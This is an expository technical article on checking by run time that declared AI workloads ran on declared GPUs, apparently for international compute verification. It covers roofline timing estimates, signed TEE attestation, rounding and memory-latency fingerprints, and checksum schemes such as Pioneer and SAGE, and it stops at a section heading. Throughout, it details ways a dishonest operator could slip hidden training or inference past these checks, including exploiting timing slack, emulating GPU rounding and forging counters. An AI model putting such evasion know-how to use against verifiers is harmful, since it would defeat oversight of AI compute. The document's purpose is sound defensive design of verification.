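# Checking by run time that a declared computation ran on declared hardware

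## What the verifier is asked to check, and why run time is evidence

Timing-based attestation is a way to check remotely what a computer is doing. The verifier sends a task to a machine it does not control, times the reply, and compares that time with how long the task should take on the hardware that the machine's operator, called the prover, claims to have. This is a form of remote attestation, which means producing evidence about a computer that a distant party can check. Commercial remote attestation systems for AI chips rely on secret keys inside the hardware, whereas timing-based attestation relies on how fast the hardware can physically work. It interests people who want to check how companies and states use AI chips, though most of the evidence for it so far comes from small laboratory studies.

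Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of AI chips is serving one approved language model to customers, and an inspector in another country wants to check this. The inspector sees only requests going in and text coming out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving what commercial model services run, lists substitutes a provider could use for the advertised model, including a smaller model when demand is high, a copy with its numbers rounded to fewer bits, and a stored answer to a similar earlier request. The inspector may also worry that the same chips are training a new model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) starts from this problem, in which the operator states what a chip runs and a verifier who does not trust the statement has to check that the chip runs nothing else. This is hard to see at the level of the chip because training and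 other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

How hard the prover will try to cheat also matters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) assumes a "covert adversary", which exploits any gap in the checking and complies only where cheating would likely be caught. This reasonably describes the operator in the example.

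The operator's declaration contains four claims:

1. The declared computation took place.
2. It took place on the declared type of hardware.
3. It took place at the declared time.
4. Nothing else ran on that hardware beside it.

### Correct answers and timely answers

A correct answer is enough to support the claim about the computation, but the claims about hardware, time and exclusive use also require the answer to arrive on time, each for a different reason.

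The verifier can check the computation by repeating the task on a machine it trusts. If the outputs match, somebody did the work, or at least knew the result. AI models complicate this a little, since the same model can give slightly different numbers on different runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* traces these differences to things the prover can report, namely the hardware setup, the software versions, the model's weights, the way the work is split over chips, and the number of requests the chip processes together. Once the prover reports them, the comparison becomes a plain pass or fail. The task can also be a real workload. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the traffic into and out of a data centre, so that inspectors can later replay the inputs on a separate cluster.

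Correct answers also give some support to the claim about hardware, because different types of chip round numbers differently. Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, told types of chip apart from a model's outputs with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy when they had white-box access to the model. With black-box access, where they saw only inputs and outputs, they did at best three times as well as random guessing. Rounding can reveal only the type of chip, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), who explore such a rounding fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, accept that a prover could hand the work to another chip of the same model. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that systems that check remote work by recomputing parts of it test whether the result is right, but not which physical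 chip produced it. A correct answer within the time limit also shows that whatever produced it was at least as fast as the declared chip. The answer must be correct for its speed to count as evidence, since any machine can return a wrong number quickly.

The verifier cannot tell from a correct answer when the work was done, because the prover could have computed it in advance. The verifier therefore sends a challenge, an unpredictable input on which the answer depends. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) uses a simple form, in which the verifier sends a nonce (a single-use random number) and rejects any reply that has the wrong nonce or arrives after a set time limit. In a timing test, the computation itself must use the random input, since a prover could otherwise attach a new nonce to an old result. The work must then have happened after the verifier sent the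 challenge and before it received the answer, so a shorter limit dates the work more precisely.

Exclusive use is the hardest of the four. A correct answer is no evidence of it, because a chip can finish the declared job properly and do something else as well. In some of Kimpson's experiments, training ran as a second process on the capacity that the declared work left spare, with target shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Customers would still get the right text. But undeclared work has to use resources, so if the declared job needs the whole chip, the extra work must delay it. If the chip spends much of the day waiting for requests, extra work can fit into the gaps without delaying anything. A timely answer therefore supports exclusive use only when the task fills the chip, and only for as long as the task lasts.

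Hidden work can also show up in a chip's power use. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one chip and, using a model fitted only to permitted work, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. But the result comes from one chip running a small model, and the method needs equipment on the operator's premises, whereas timing needs only a connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats checking for large undeclared uses of AI chips as a separate goal.

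### The hardware in brief

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. A GPU sits inside an ordinary computer, called the host, whose central processor (CPU) gives it work. Each piece of work is a program called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), which the host launches on the GPU.

The GPU spreads a kernel over its streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that make up most of the chip. Each has its own scheduler, its own arithmetic units and a small amount of very fast memory. In recent GPUs, the multiprocessors also contain tensor cores, units that only multiply and add small matrices. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90 per cent of the model's floating-point operations (operations on numbers with fractional parts) in analyses cited by Monfared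 and colleagues. A GPU that does this work on its general-purpose units instead of its tensor cores is therefore far slower.

Run time depends on where the data is stored as much as on the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the large, fast memory in the same package as the GPU. Data in the host's memory has to reach the GPU over the PCIe link, which is much slower than HBM, so a job whose data is in the host's memory takes noticeably longer.

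A GPU works in steps called cycles, and its clock frequency is the number of cycles it completes per second. The GPU can change this frequency while it works, so the same program can take different amounts of time to produce the same answer. A job of 1.5 billion cycles, for example, takes 1 second at 1.5 gigahertz and 1.25 seconds at 1.2 gigahertz.

### What early and late answers mean

For any fixed way of doing a task there is a number of operations to get through, and every chip has a highest rate at which it can perform them. If the task needs *W* operations and the chip can do at most *R* per second, no honest answer can arrive in less than

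*t*<sub>min</sub> = *W* / *R*

seconds. Multiplying two square matrices with 32,768 rows each in the usual way takes about 70 trillion operations. On an imaginary chip with a ceiling of 1,000 trillion operations per second, that is about 70 milliseconds. Real runs take longer, because no chip keeps up its peak rate throughout and the question and answer have to travel.

Suppose the answer comes back correct after 40 milliseconds. The declared chip cannot have done the computation that fast, so the claim as stated is false, but the verifier does not learn which part. The prover may have used a faster chip, several chips, or lower-precision arithmetic than it declared (if the check tolerates rounding), or it may have guessed the challenge and prepared the answer in advance. The refutation is also only as reliable as the value of *W*. Some known methods multiply large matrices with fewer operations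 than the usual one, and a prover who uses one of them can beat the 70 milliseconds on the declared chip without lying about the hardware. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes an attestation system in which a GPU has to return a correct checksum of its own code within an expected time. The system requires the program to be as fast as possible, because otherwise a cheat could write a faster version and use the time saved to forge the result.

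A prover can make a fast chip pass for a slow one by holding back its answer until a plausible time, so a careful cheat will not answer early. But it cannot answer faster than its hardware allows. The useful tests are therefore those in which cheating takes extra time and makes the answer late.

Late answers are less conclusive. If the correct product arrives after 140 milliseconds, the evidence that the computation was done is as strong as before, but up to half of the chip's time is unexplained. The delay could come from undeclared work, a slower chip than the declared one, a GPU that lowered its clock because it was hot or had reached a power limit, or a busy network. Ivanov and colleagues note that GPU run times vary even without interference, because of scheduling and caching. A late answer is more suspicious if honest runs are rarely that late. To judge this, the verifier needs a reference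 model that predicts the run time for the given job on the given hardware, along with its normal spread.

The same uncertainty leaves room for cheating inside the limit. Suppose honest runs usually take 80 milliseconds, but a prover with better code can finish in 72. It can then spend 8 milliseconds per task, a tenth of the chip's time, on undeclared work and still look normal. This spare time or capacity is called slack. Timing runs more precisely does not remove it, so the verifier has to find a faster honest program or narrow the spread of honest run times.

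### Attestation with a key inside the chip

Chip makers already sell another kind of attestation, which relies on digital signatures rather than timing. It is part of confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a customer's data and program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's owner cannot read. NVIDIA does not document much of how confidential computing works on its H100 GPU, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced it together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

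NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each GPU at manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware (the software built into the device), and it uses the second key to sign its reports. The verifier checks the chain of certificates up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, and then checks the signature on the report. The report holds 64 records, each containing a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier compares these records with NVIDIA's published reference values, called golden measurements. NVIDIA also offers the whole check as a cloud service, which returns a signed result.

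If everything matches, the verifier has strong evidence that a genuine GPU of a known model is running approved firmware in an approved configuration. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every statement the check can return. These statements cover the hardware model, the firmware and driver versions, the state of secure boot and the debugging facilities, whether the nonce is the one the verifier sent, and whether the measurements match the reference values. None of them covers which program the GPU ran, how long it ran, or how much of the chip it used.

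Signatures from the host can fill part of that gap. In the design that *C8s* (2026) describes, the host's CPU signs a digest covering everything from the firmware to the deployed workload, so an outsider can confirm which software the protected machine loaded. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that attested inference could also confirm that a specific model produced a given output, though it finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the attestation exchange as typically a one-time event at startup, so current evidence dates from the start of the job. For the inspector in the example, this would largely settle the type of hardware and the software loaded on it, but not what the cluster did for the rest of the month. A valid report from one GPU also reveals nothing about a second GPU that the operator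 never mentioned.

Signed attestation can also fail when nobody has tampered with anything. NVIDIA warned customers that a repair that switches off faulty memory channels changes a GPU's measurements, which makes older drivers report a mismatch.

A more serious difficulty is that the operator has the machine in its own building. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise a 2025 attack that let them run GPU workloads without the protections while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. The attack also affected AMD's server processors, and AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. This may be acceptable to a company that rents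 computers from a cloud provider, since it can rely on the provider to guard the building. An inspector cannot rely on the provider, because the provider is the party under inspection. Run time is therefore appealing as evidence because it needs no secret in the hardware, and a prover cannot extract and copy a chip's speed as it can a key.

But timing also requires assumptions. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact configuration, including its clock speed. They run the verifier in a protected area of the host's CPU, so their system still relies on a TEE for that part.

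### Four trust settings

How far a verifier has to rely on timing depends on what else it can trust. Monfared and colleagues distinguish four settings.

| Setting | What the verifier can trust | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted host, untrusted GPU | Nothing on the prover's side; the prover may have altered or virtualised both | Everything except what shows from outside, such as delays from competing work or from slow memory |
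| TEE on the host only | A protected program on the host, which can create challenges and log the replies | Whether the GPU behaves correctly |
| Confidential computing on both | A secure channel between host and GPU that the vendor supports | Control of the firmware, and how the GPU's capacity is used |
| Trusted host, untrusted GPU | The host, for example because it resists tampering or starts only approved software | What the GPU does, apart from coarse signs of competing work or slow memory |

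The settings differ in where the verifier can measure time. A trusted program on the host can time the GPU across the PCIe link, where Ivanov and colleagues put the delay at about 500 nanoseconds. If the verifier can trust nothing at the prover's end, it has to time the reply from its own side of the network, where delays are far longer and less regular. It also cannot trust the clock speed, temperature or usage figures that the prover's machine reports, although these would explain why an honest prover answered late.

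Monfared and colleagues concentrate on the setting with no trust at all, which fits the inspector and the foreign operator. They call their measurements heuristic indicators of use, offer no proof that a computation ran correctly, and leave the time limits and error rates to later work. Without those, a verifier can tell that one run was slower than another, but not yet whether a run was too slow.

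## Predicting how long the declared job should take

The verifier needs its reference model of the declared job before it sends a challenge. It can calculate the job's run time from the chip's specifications, measure it by running the same job on a trusted chip of the same type, or simulate the chip in software. Calculation takes the least effort and is the least exact, but it shows which part of the chip limits the job's speed. This determines how much undeclared work could run alongside the job.

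### Calculating the time from the specifications

A GPU running a job has to move data in from memory and do arithmetic on it. It can do both at once, because some groups of threads calculate while others wait for data. The slower of the two activities therefore sets the run time:

*T* ≈ max(*F* / *P*, *M* / *B*)

Here *F* is the number of operations in the job and *P* is the chip's peak rate, so *F* / *P* is the minimum time written earlier as *W* / *R*. *M* is the number of bytes that move between the memory and the processors, and *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The job is memory-bound if *M* / *B* is larger than *F* / *P*, and compute-bound if it is smaller. The job's arithmetic intensity, *F* / *M*, is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. A job is compute-bound when its intensity is higher than the chip's ratio of peak rate to bandwidth, *P* / *B*.

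The formula gives something closer to a minimum run time than to a forecast, because it omits several overheads. Real programs reach neither the peak rate of arithmetic nor the full bandwidth, and arithmetic and data transfer overlap only partly. The host needs time to launch each kernel, and chips that share a model have to exchange results. The chip's clock may also slow down.

*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reports how fast an NVIDIA H100 ran OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Serving one request at a time, the GPU processed 225 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, including those in the users' prompts. At the usual 16 bits each, the weights take up 5.4 GB. If the memory delivered 2 TB per second, the slower of the two bandwidths on NVIDIA's H100 datasheet, the GPU could read all the weights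 in 2.7 milliseconds and generate about 370 tokens per second. The measured rate was about 40 per cent lower, even with the prompt tokens included, so a verifier that used the formula alone would have accused an honest operator.

### One token for one user

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and a conventional model uses all its weights for every token. Suppose the declared job is to run a model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, for one user on one H100. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the SXM version of the chip has 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second and a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The datasheet marks the last figure with an asterisk, and Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists it as the rate with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips weights that are zero. For an ordinary model, the peak is half that,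 or 1,979 trillion.

At one byte per weight, the chip has to read 70 GB for each token, which takes 70 / 3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds. It also does one multiplication and one addition per weight, a total of 140 billion operations, which take about 0.07 milliseconds. The predicted time is therefore 21 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 0.3 per cent of it.

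So the run time here measures memory traffic. If tokens arrive every 21 milliseconds, the verifier has some evidence that the prover's hardware read 70 GB at the declared bandwidth, but almost none about what the arithmetic units did during that time.

A prover could use the idle arithmetic units for work that needs many operations per byte moved. Multiplying two square matrices of 8-bit numbers with 16,384 rows each takes about 8.8 trillion operations, or 4.4 milliseconds of arithmetic. If the chip reads each matrix once and writes the result once, it moves 0.8 GB, which takes 0.24 milliseconds. Four such multiplications would fit into the idle arithmetic time of a single token, and moving their data would delay the token by about 1 millisecond, or 5 per cent.

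This is the best case for the cheat. In practice the chip would read parts of the matrices more than once, the two jobs would compete for the same schedulers and fast memory, and the declared weights leave only 10 GB of memory free. But even a perfect timing match does not rule out undeclared arithmetic in a memory-bound job, and training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications.

### When arithmetic sets the time

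The single-user job performs 2 operations per byte, while the H100 needs about 590 to keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy. A job gets closer to 590 if the chip uses each weight for many tokens per read.

When the model processes a long prompt, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the 70-billion-weight model needs about 1,150 trillion operations, which take 0.58 seconds, while reading the weights still takes only 21 milliseconds.

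Training time can be predicted in a similar way. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, three times as many as generating text. A training step on 500,000 tokens for a model with 2 billion weights therefore takes 6,000 trillion operations. At the H100's 16-bit rate of about 989 trillion operations per second, the step takes about 6.1 seconds. Memory bandwidth would become the limit only if the step moved more than 20 TB of data.

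In a compute-bound job, undeclared training would have to take arithmetic time from the declared work, which would delay it. But the memory is idle for part of the job. While the H100 processes the long prompt, it could also read a hidden 7 GB model about 270 times and generate a token each time, with very little extra arithmetic. Timing a compute-bound job is therefore better at exposing hidden training than hidden text generation.

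#### Large batches of users

A service can also reuse each weight by generating tokens for many users at once, in what is called a batch. If the weights were the only data, about 300 users would be enough to make the job compute-bound. But each conversation also needs a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for its earlier tokens and which the chip has to read again for every new token. With *b* users and *K* bytes of cache per user, the arithmetic intensity is roughly

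*F* / *M* ≈ (140 × 10<sup>9</sup> × *b*) / (70 × 10<sup>9</sup> + *b* × *K*)

if one ignores the small amount of arithmetic on the cache itself. As the batch grows, this approaches 140 × 10<sup>9</sup> / *K*. If each cache is larger than about 0.24 GB, the intensity stays below 590 however many users there are. The H100 in the example would run out of memory much earlier anyway, since its free 10 GB hold only about 40 caches of that size.

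Recasens and colleagues ran four models of 1.3 to 13 billion weights on an H100 and found that memory remained the bottleneck even at the largest batches that fitted, although engineers often assume that large batches use the arithmetic units fully. The kernels that read the cache spent more than half of their cycles waiting for data. Increasing the batch from 1 to 256 requests raised OPT-2.7B's throughput only 34-fold.

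Running additional copies of a model on the same GPU raised total output by 34 per cent for the smallest model and by 7 per cent for OPT-2.7B. A GPU that had seemed fully loaded therefore had room for more work. A verifier would notice if the first copy slowed down, but total output does not show whether it did.

A job can also change from compute-bound to memory-bound when it moves to a newer chip. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) breaks down the time that matrix multiplications take while a model reads its prompts. On NVIDIA's older A100, compute-bound multiplications made up about 67 per cent of this time for a single prompt and 96 per cent for a batch of 16. On the H100, whose arithmetic is much faster, all the multiplications were memory-bound in the cases it analysed, though a long enough prompt would still make them compute-bound.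 A verifier therefore has to redo the calculation for each chip.

Predictions are probably least reliable for large batches of long conversations, which a busy commercial service would often process. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes a lightweight way to predict the performance of language-model services, notes that few researchers have analysed such workloads at the level of individual kernels.

### What the prover has to declare

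The same model has a different predicted time in every configuration. The table shows the formula's predictions for the 70-billion-weight model, excluding all overheads.

| Declared set-up | Data each chip reads per token | Predicted time per token |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 SXM, 8-bit weights, one user | 70 GB | 21 ms |
| One H100 PCIe, 8-bit weights, one user | 70 GB | 35 ms |
| One H100 SXM, 4-bit weights, one user | 35 GB | 10 ms |
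| One H100 SXM, 8-bit weights, 32 users | 70 GB, plus up to 10 GB of caches | 21 to 24 ms |
| Two H100 SXM, every layer split between them | 35 GB, both at once | 10 ms, plus time to exchange results |
| Two H100 SXM, half of the layers on each | 35 GB, one after the other | 21 ms, plus time to pass results on |

A prover that declares 8-bit weights but uses 4-bit weights can finish in half the time, hold back the answer, and use the remaining time for something else. The verifier can check the number format from the answers, because the format affects how they are rounded. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya ran a model on an A100 and repeated the work on an H100 to see which undeclared changes would still be visible. Switching between two 4-bit formats changed the output 21 to 27 times as much as switching the chip did.

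Batch size is harder to check. According to the table, serving 32 users takes barely longer than serving one, and Recasens and colleagues found that the total run time of OPT-2.7B stayed nearly constant up to a batch of 32. A prover could therefore add unreported requests to a declared batch without adding much run time. Batch size often affects rounding too, because the software chooses different kernels for different batches. But in Cankaya's comparison between an A100 and an H100, this effect was no larger than the effect of the chip itself. Some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical output, and when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference. Unless the verifier can reproduce the declared chip's output bit for bit, it has little evidence of the batch size beyond the prover's declaration.

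Splitting a model over several chips creates a larger loophole. If two chips each hold half of the layers, a single user's token passes through them in turn, and each chip is idle while the other works. Cankaya ran a model on one, two and four A100s with the layers divided this way and got the same output bits each time. So a prover could declare two chips, run the whole model on one, and return the expected bits in about the expected time, leaving the second chip free.

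The software version matters because it determines which kernels run and how much data they move. Recasens and colleagues explain that in standard programs for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, memory traffic grows with the square of the text's length. A newer program called FlashAttention avoids much of this traffic. Cankaya found that intermediate values differed by 1 to 5 per cent between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, because the newer library used different kernels. Going from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100. These differences are in values rather than run times, but different kernels rarely take exactly the same time, so a cautious verifier would renew its reference whenever the prover updates its software.

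### Measuring on a trusted chip

Measurement captures the overheads that the formula omits. The verifier obtains a chip of the declared type, installs the declared software, runs the job repeatedly, and records the run times and their spread. It needs at least one chip of every type that provers declare, and preferably several, because chips of the same model vary. For a job that runs on thousands of chips, the verifier would have to test a small part and calculate the rest.

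A reference can include more than the total time. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting when an attacker has interfered with a GPU program by comparing the run with recordings of trusted runs. The recordings contain readings from performance counters, circuits in the chip that count events such as executed instructions and memory reads. A very short marker program runs before and after each kernel and produces an unusual count, so the checking software can split the recording into kernels and compare each with its own reference. Without this split, small delays early in a program would shift everything that follows. The software treats a stretch of the recording as a match if its correlation with the reference is above 0.8, and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

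They tested it with four attacks on two GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060. For each program, they recorded 100 reference runs, 100 normal runs and 100 attacked runs. The attacks redirected a kernel to malicious code, skipped layers of a neural network, corrupted the memory, or slowed it down. Depending on the attack, the system detected 95 to 100 per cent of the attacked runs on average and raised false alarms on 2 to 9 per cent of the normal ones. It did worst on very short kernels, where the counters gave fewer than 20 readings. One sorting program had false alarms in 25 per cent of normal runs.

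These results do not carry over directly to a dishonest operator. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the counters are trustworthy and that the attacker is an outsider without special privileges. An operator fully controls the host and, as Monfared and colleagues point out, can therefore reset, forge or suppress the counters. NVIDIA's counter interface also covers only kernels in the same context as the monitoring program, so undeclared work in a separate process would be detectable only through the disturbance it causes.

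One of their robustness tests suggests how large this disturbance might be. A neural network running alone had an average similarity of 0.98 with its reference, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.95 with three more copies of the network on the same GPU, and 0.90 with a simple vector-addition program running beside the network. Almusaddar and colleagues treat these additional programs as noise that the system should tolerate, but a verifier with a threshold loose enough to tolerate them would miss the undeclared work it is looking for.

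### Simulating the chip

A simulator is a program that imitates a chip's internal steps and counts the cycles a job would take. It can produce a reference for a chip that the verifier cannot buy, or that nobody has built yet. Almusaddar and colleagues used one to test a version of their system with the monitoring circuits inside the GPU. In the simulation, these circuits slowed programs by 0.4 to 9.2 per cent, with an average of 4.6 per cent. A verifier would have to include such a slowdown in its reference, or honest runs would look suspiciously slow.

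But the simulated chip resembled NVIDIA's GTX 480, an old graphics card with 15 streaming multiprocessors, whereas the H100 SXM has 132. A simulator that follows every cycle also runs far more slowly than the real chip, and it needs design details that chip makers do not fully publish. So a trusted sample is likely to give a better reference for a current AI chip.

### Identifying the chip from its memory delays

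All of these references depend on the declared chip doing the work. One way to check this is to measure delays inside the chip. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay measured how many cycles each streaming multiprocessor needs to reach each region of memory. Their program lets one multiprocessor work at a time and makes it follow a chain of addresses, where each read must finish before the next can start. The results form a matrix with one row per multiprocessor and one column per memory region.

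The pattern in this matrix reflects the design of the chip. The multiprocessors in NVIDIA's V100 did not divide into groups. The H200's fell into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's part of the memory system took 31 extra cycles. The B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, showed two groups of 74, with delays of 278 cycles within a piece and 308 between pieces. The measurements were also stable, with the delay of a typical multiprocessor varying by only 0.09 cycles on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours.

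The program combines a short summary of the matrix with hashes of the code, settings and data, and with network delays that give a rough location. A verifier can check the resulting topology certificate without owning a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested five GPUs, each a different model. Their identity test distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. They did not try it on two chips of the same model, and they leave that case to earlier research.

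The greater difficulty for a remote inspector is that the measurements come from a clock on the prover's chip, through software on the prover's host. The 30 extra cycles on the B200 last about 15 nanoseconds, too short for anyone to time over a network. The inspector can use the hashes to check that nobody changed the summary after it was made, but not that the program ran. A prover that had measured a genuine B200 once could probably invent convincing data afterwards. The method is better suited to a customer checking whether a cloud provider has swapped the rented GPU than to an inspector facing an operator willing to forge the measurements.

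### Identifying the chip from its rounding

Rounding evidence is in the answer itself, so it does not depend on the prover's clock. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. Zhang and Foerster illustrate this with rounding to whole numbers. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding 100.4 to that gives 101. Different generations of tensor cores add numbers in different groupings, and no program can change the grouping within a single tensor-core instruction.

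The resulting fingerprint usually identifies a family of chips rather than a particular product. Zhang and Foerster could not tell an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, which belongs to the same generation. Cankaya found that the H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 produced identical bits, while the A100 and the L40S each differed from those three.

Run time can distinguish some of these chips. Spheron lists a bandwidth of 2 TB per second for the H100 PCIe and 3.9 TB per second for the NVL, so the 70-billion-weight model would need 35 milliseconds per token on the PCIe version and 18 on the NVL. This test would therefore catch a PCIe card declared as an NVL, but an operator could declare an NVL card as a PCIe card by delaying its output, which would leave the card free almost half the time.

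A verifier may not need the model's internal numbers. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, identified GPUs from text replies alone. They used prompts on which a tiny numerical difference can change the reply, such as questions for which the model gives "yes" and "no" almost equal probability. They trained a classifier on 30 combinations of software and three GPU types, the H100, the A100 and the L4.

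When the model always chose its most likely next token, the classifier named the GPU correctly every time, and in some cases 113 prompts were enough to identify both the GPU and the software. When the model chose its tokens partly at random, as chat services often do, accuracy fell to between 58 and 78 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Accuracy also fell when the service used a batch size missing from the classifier's training data, to between 68 and 97 per cent depending on the model. The verifier therefore still depends on the prover's declarations, and needs a reference system for every chip the prover might be using.

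Software can also imitate the fingerprint. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In tests on parts of a model with 4 billion weights, its output matched the GPUs' in every bit, except in one step on the H100 with a very short text. The program is meant to let a verifier check a GPU's work without owning the GPU, but a prover could also use it to produce an H100's exact output without an H100. Correct bits therefore show only which chip's rounding rules the prover followed.

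The remaining obstacle for a forger is time. Cankaya only estimates how much computation emulation needs, so this comparison is rough. Cankaya assumes a large server CPU that sustains about 16 trillion operations per second, and expects emulation to take at least ten times the usual work. At ten times the work, the 8,192-token prompt would keep one CPU busy for about 12 minutes, compared with 0.58 seconds on the H100.

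Emulating one GPU on another might be faster, but none of these studies has demonstrated it. The second GPU's tensor cores round in their own fixed way, so the emulator would probably have to use the general-purpose units. According to NVIDIA's figures, the H100's general-purpose units are about 15 times slower at 32-bit arithmetic than its tensor cores are at 16-bit arithmetic.

Emulation is a more serious threat when the job involves little arithmetic. The same CPU would take about 86 milliseconds to generate a single token for one user, only four times as long as the H100. A few CPUs together might keep up if their own memory could deliver the weights fast enough. A verifier using rounding as evidence of the hardware should therefore time a long prompt or another compute-bound job, on which the emulator is hundreds of times too slow.

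## Checksum programs that slow down when someone tampers with them

A prover with the declared chip can still run a different program on it. Researchers first developed timing-based attestation to detect this, using a program that computes a checksum over its own code. A checksum is a short number calculated from longer data so that changing the data almost always changes the number. The verifier's challenge affects the whole calculation.

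A correct checksum alone doesn't prove that the program is unaltered, because the prover could alter the program, keep an unaltered copy, and calculate the checksum from the copy. But using the copy requires extra instructions, and the designers try to write the program so that extra instructions always take extra time. If they succeed, an altered program returns either a wrong checksum or a late one.

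### From SWATT to Pioneer

SWATT, published in 2004, used this method on small embedded devices. As Ivanov and colleagues describe it, the program reads the device's memory in a pseudo-random order, which looks random but is determined by a starting value. Malicious code cannot predict which read will reach a location it has changed, so it has to inspect every read, and the small delays add up. SWATT reads the whole memory, which takes too long on machines with large memories.

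Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), avoided this problem by checking only a small program, which then checks a larger one. They built their system for an Intel Pentium IV Xeon, an ordinary server processor of the time. It works in five steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts its clock.
2. The small program uses the nonce to compute a checksum over its own code, and returns the result.
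3. The verifier rejects a late answer. If the answer is on time, the verifier compares it with its own calculation.
4. The small program computes a hash of the program that the verifier wants to run, again using the nonce, and returns that too.
5. The small program starts the larger one, with interrupts switched off so that nothing else can take over the processor.

After the third step, the verifier has what Seshadri and colleagues call a dynamic root of trust, running software that it can rely on to check the rest. They used it to protect a detector for rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. The detector found every publicly known rootkit for version 2.6 of the Linux kernel.

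The method relied on strong assumptions. The verifier had to know the processor model, its clock speed and the delay of its memory. The machine could have only one processor, running one thread at a time, and an attacker could change any software but no hardware. The method also assumed that the machine could not get help from a faster computer. Seshadri and colleagues suggest ensuring this by connecting the machine directly to the verifier with a cable. Researchers at MITRE later tried a similar method over a company network.

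### How SAGE checks a GPU

SAGE brought the method to a GPU, NVIDIA's A100. An outside party can check the verifier program in the host's TEE through the CPU's own attestation. In the version published in 2023, the process runs as follows:

1. The GPU reserves a region of its memory, and the verifier copies the checksum program into the beginning of it. Pseudo-random values fill the rest.
2. The verifier sends a separate challenge to each of the A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors, which use the challenges as seeds, or starting values, for their threads.
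3. Each thread reads a word from the region. The thread's current checksum determines the address, so the thread cannot know where to read before it has finished the preceding calculation.
4. The thread adds the word to its checksum and carries out a series of shifts and additions whose order affects the result. For example, doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 first and then doubling gives 8.
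5. The program overwrites a number inside one of its own instructions with the current checksum. An attacker who runs a modified copy elsewhere in memory has to make the same change there, every time.
6. After many rounds of reading and calculating, the GPU adds up the checksums, first within each group of 32 threads, then within each larger block, then over the whole chip. It returns a single number.
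7. If the number is correct and on time, the verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key.
8. The checksum program then starts the user's program itself, leaving no gap in which an attacker could start something else.

The secret key lets the verifier keep sending commands and data through an untrusted host. The two sides establish the key with the Diffie-Hellman method, in which each sends a public number and both can derive the same secret, but an eavesdropper cannot. With this method alone, the verifier could not know whose public number it had received, so SAGE ties the number to the timed checksum.

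The verifier makes a hash chain by hashing a value and then hashing the result, and uses the end of the chain as its challenge. The GPU computes the checksum from this challenge, combines it with a random number, and builds its own hash chain. It returns the end of that chain with an authentication code that uses the checksum as its key. The code that computes the checksum is public, so an outsider could compute it too, but supposedly not within the time limit. The checksum therefore stays secret long enough to identify the GPU. The two sides then reveal earlier values in their chains. Reversing a hash is practically impossible, so each value must come from whoever sent the end of the chain. Ivanov and colleagues verified this exchange with an automated proof tool, but they assumed that the checksum stays secret for that long.

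The verifier also has to compute the checksum itself on a CPU to know the correct answer. This took 21.6 seconds on an AMD server and 102 seconds on an Intel one, compared with half a second on the GPU.

### Why the program has to be the fastest possible

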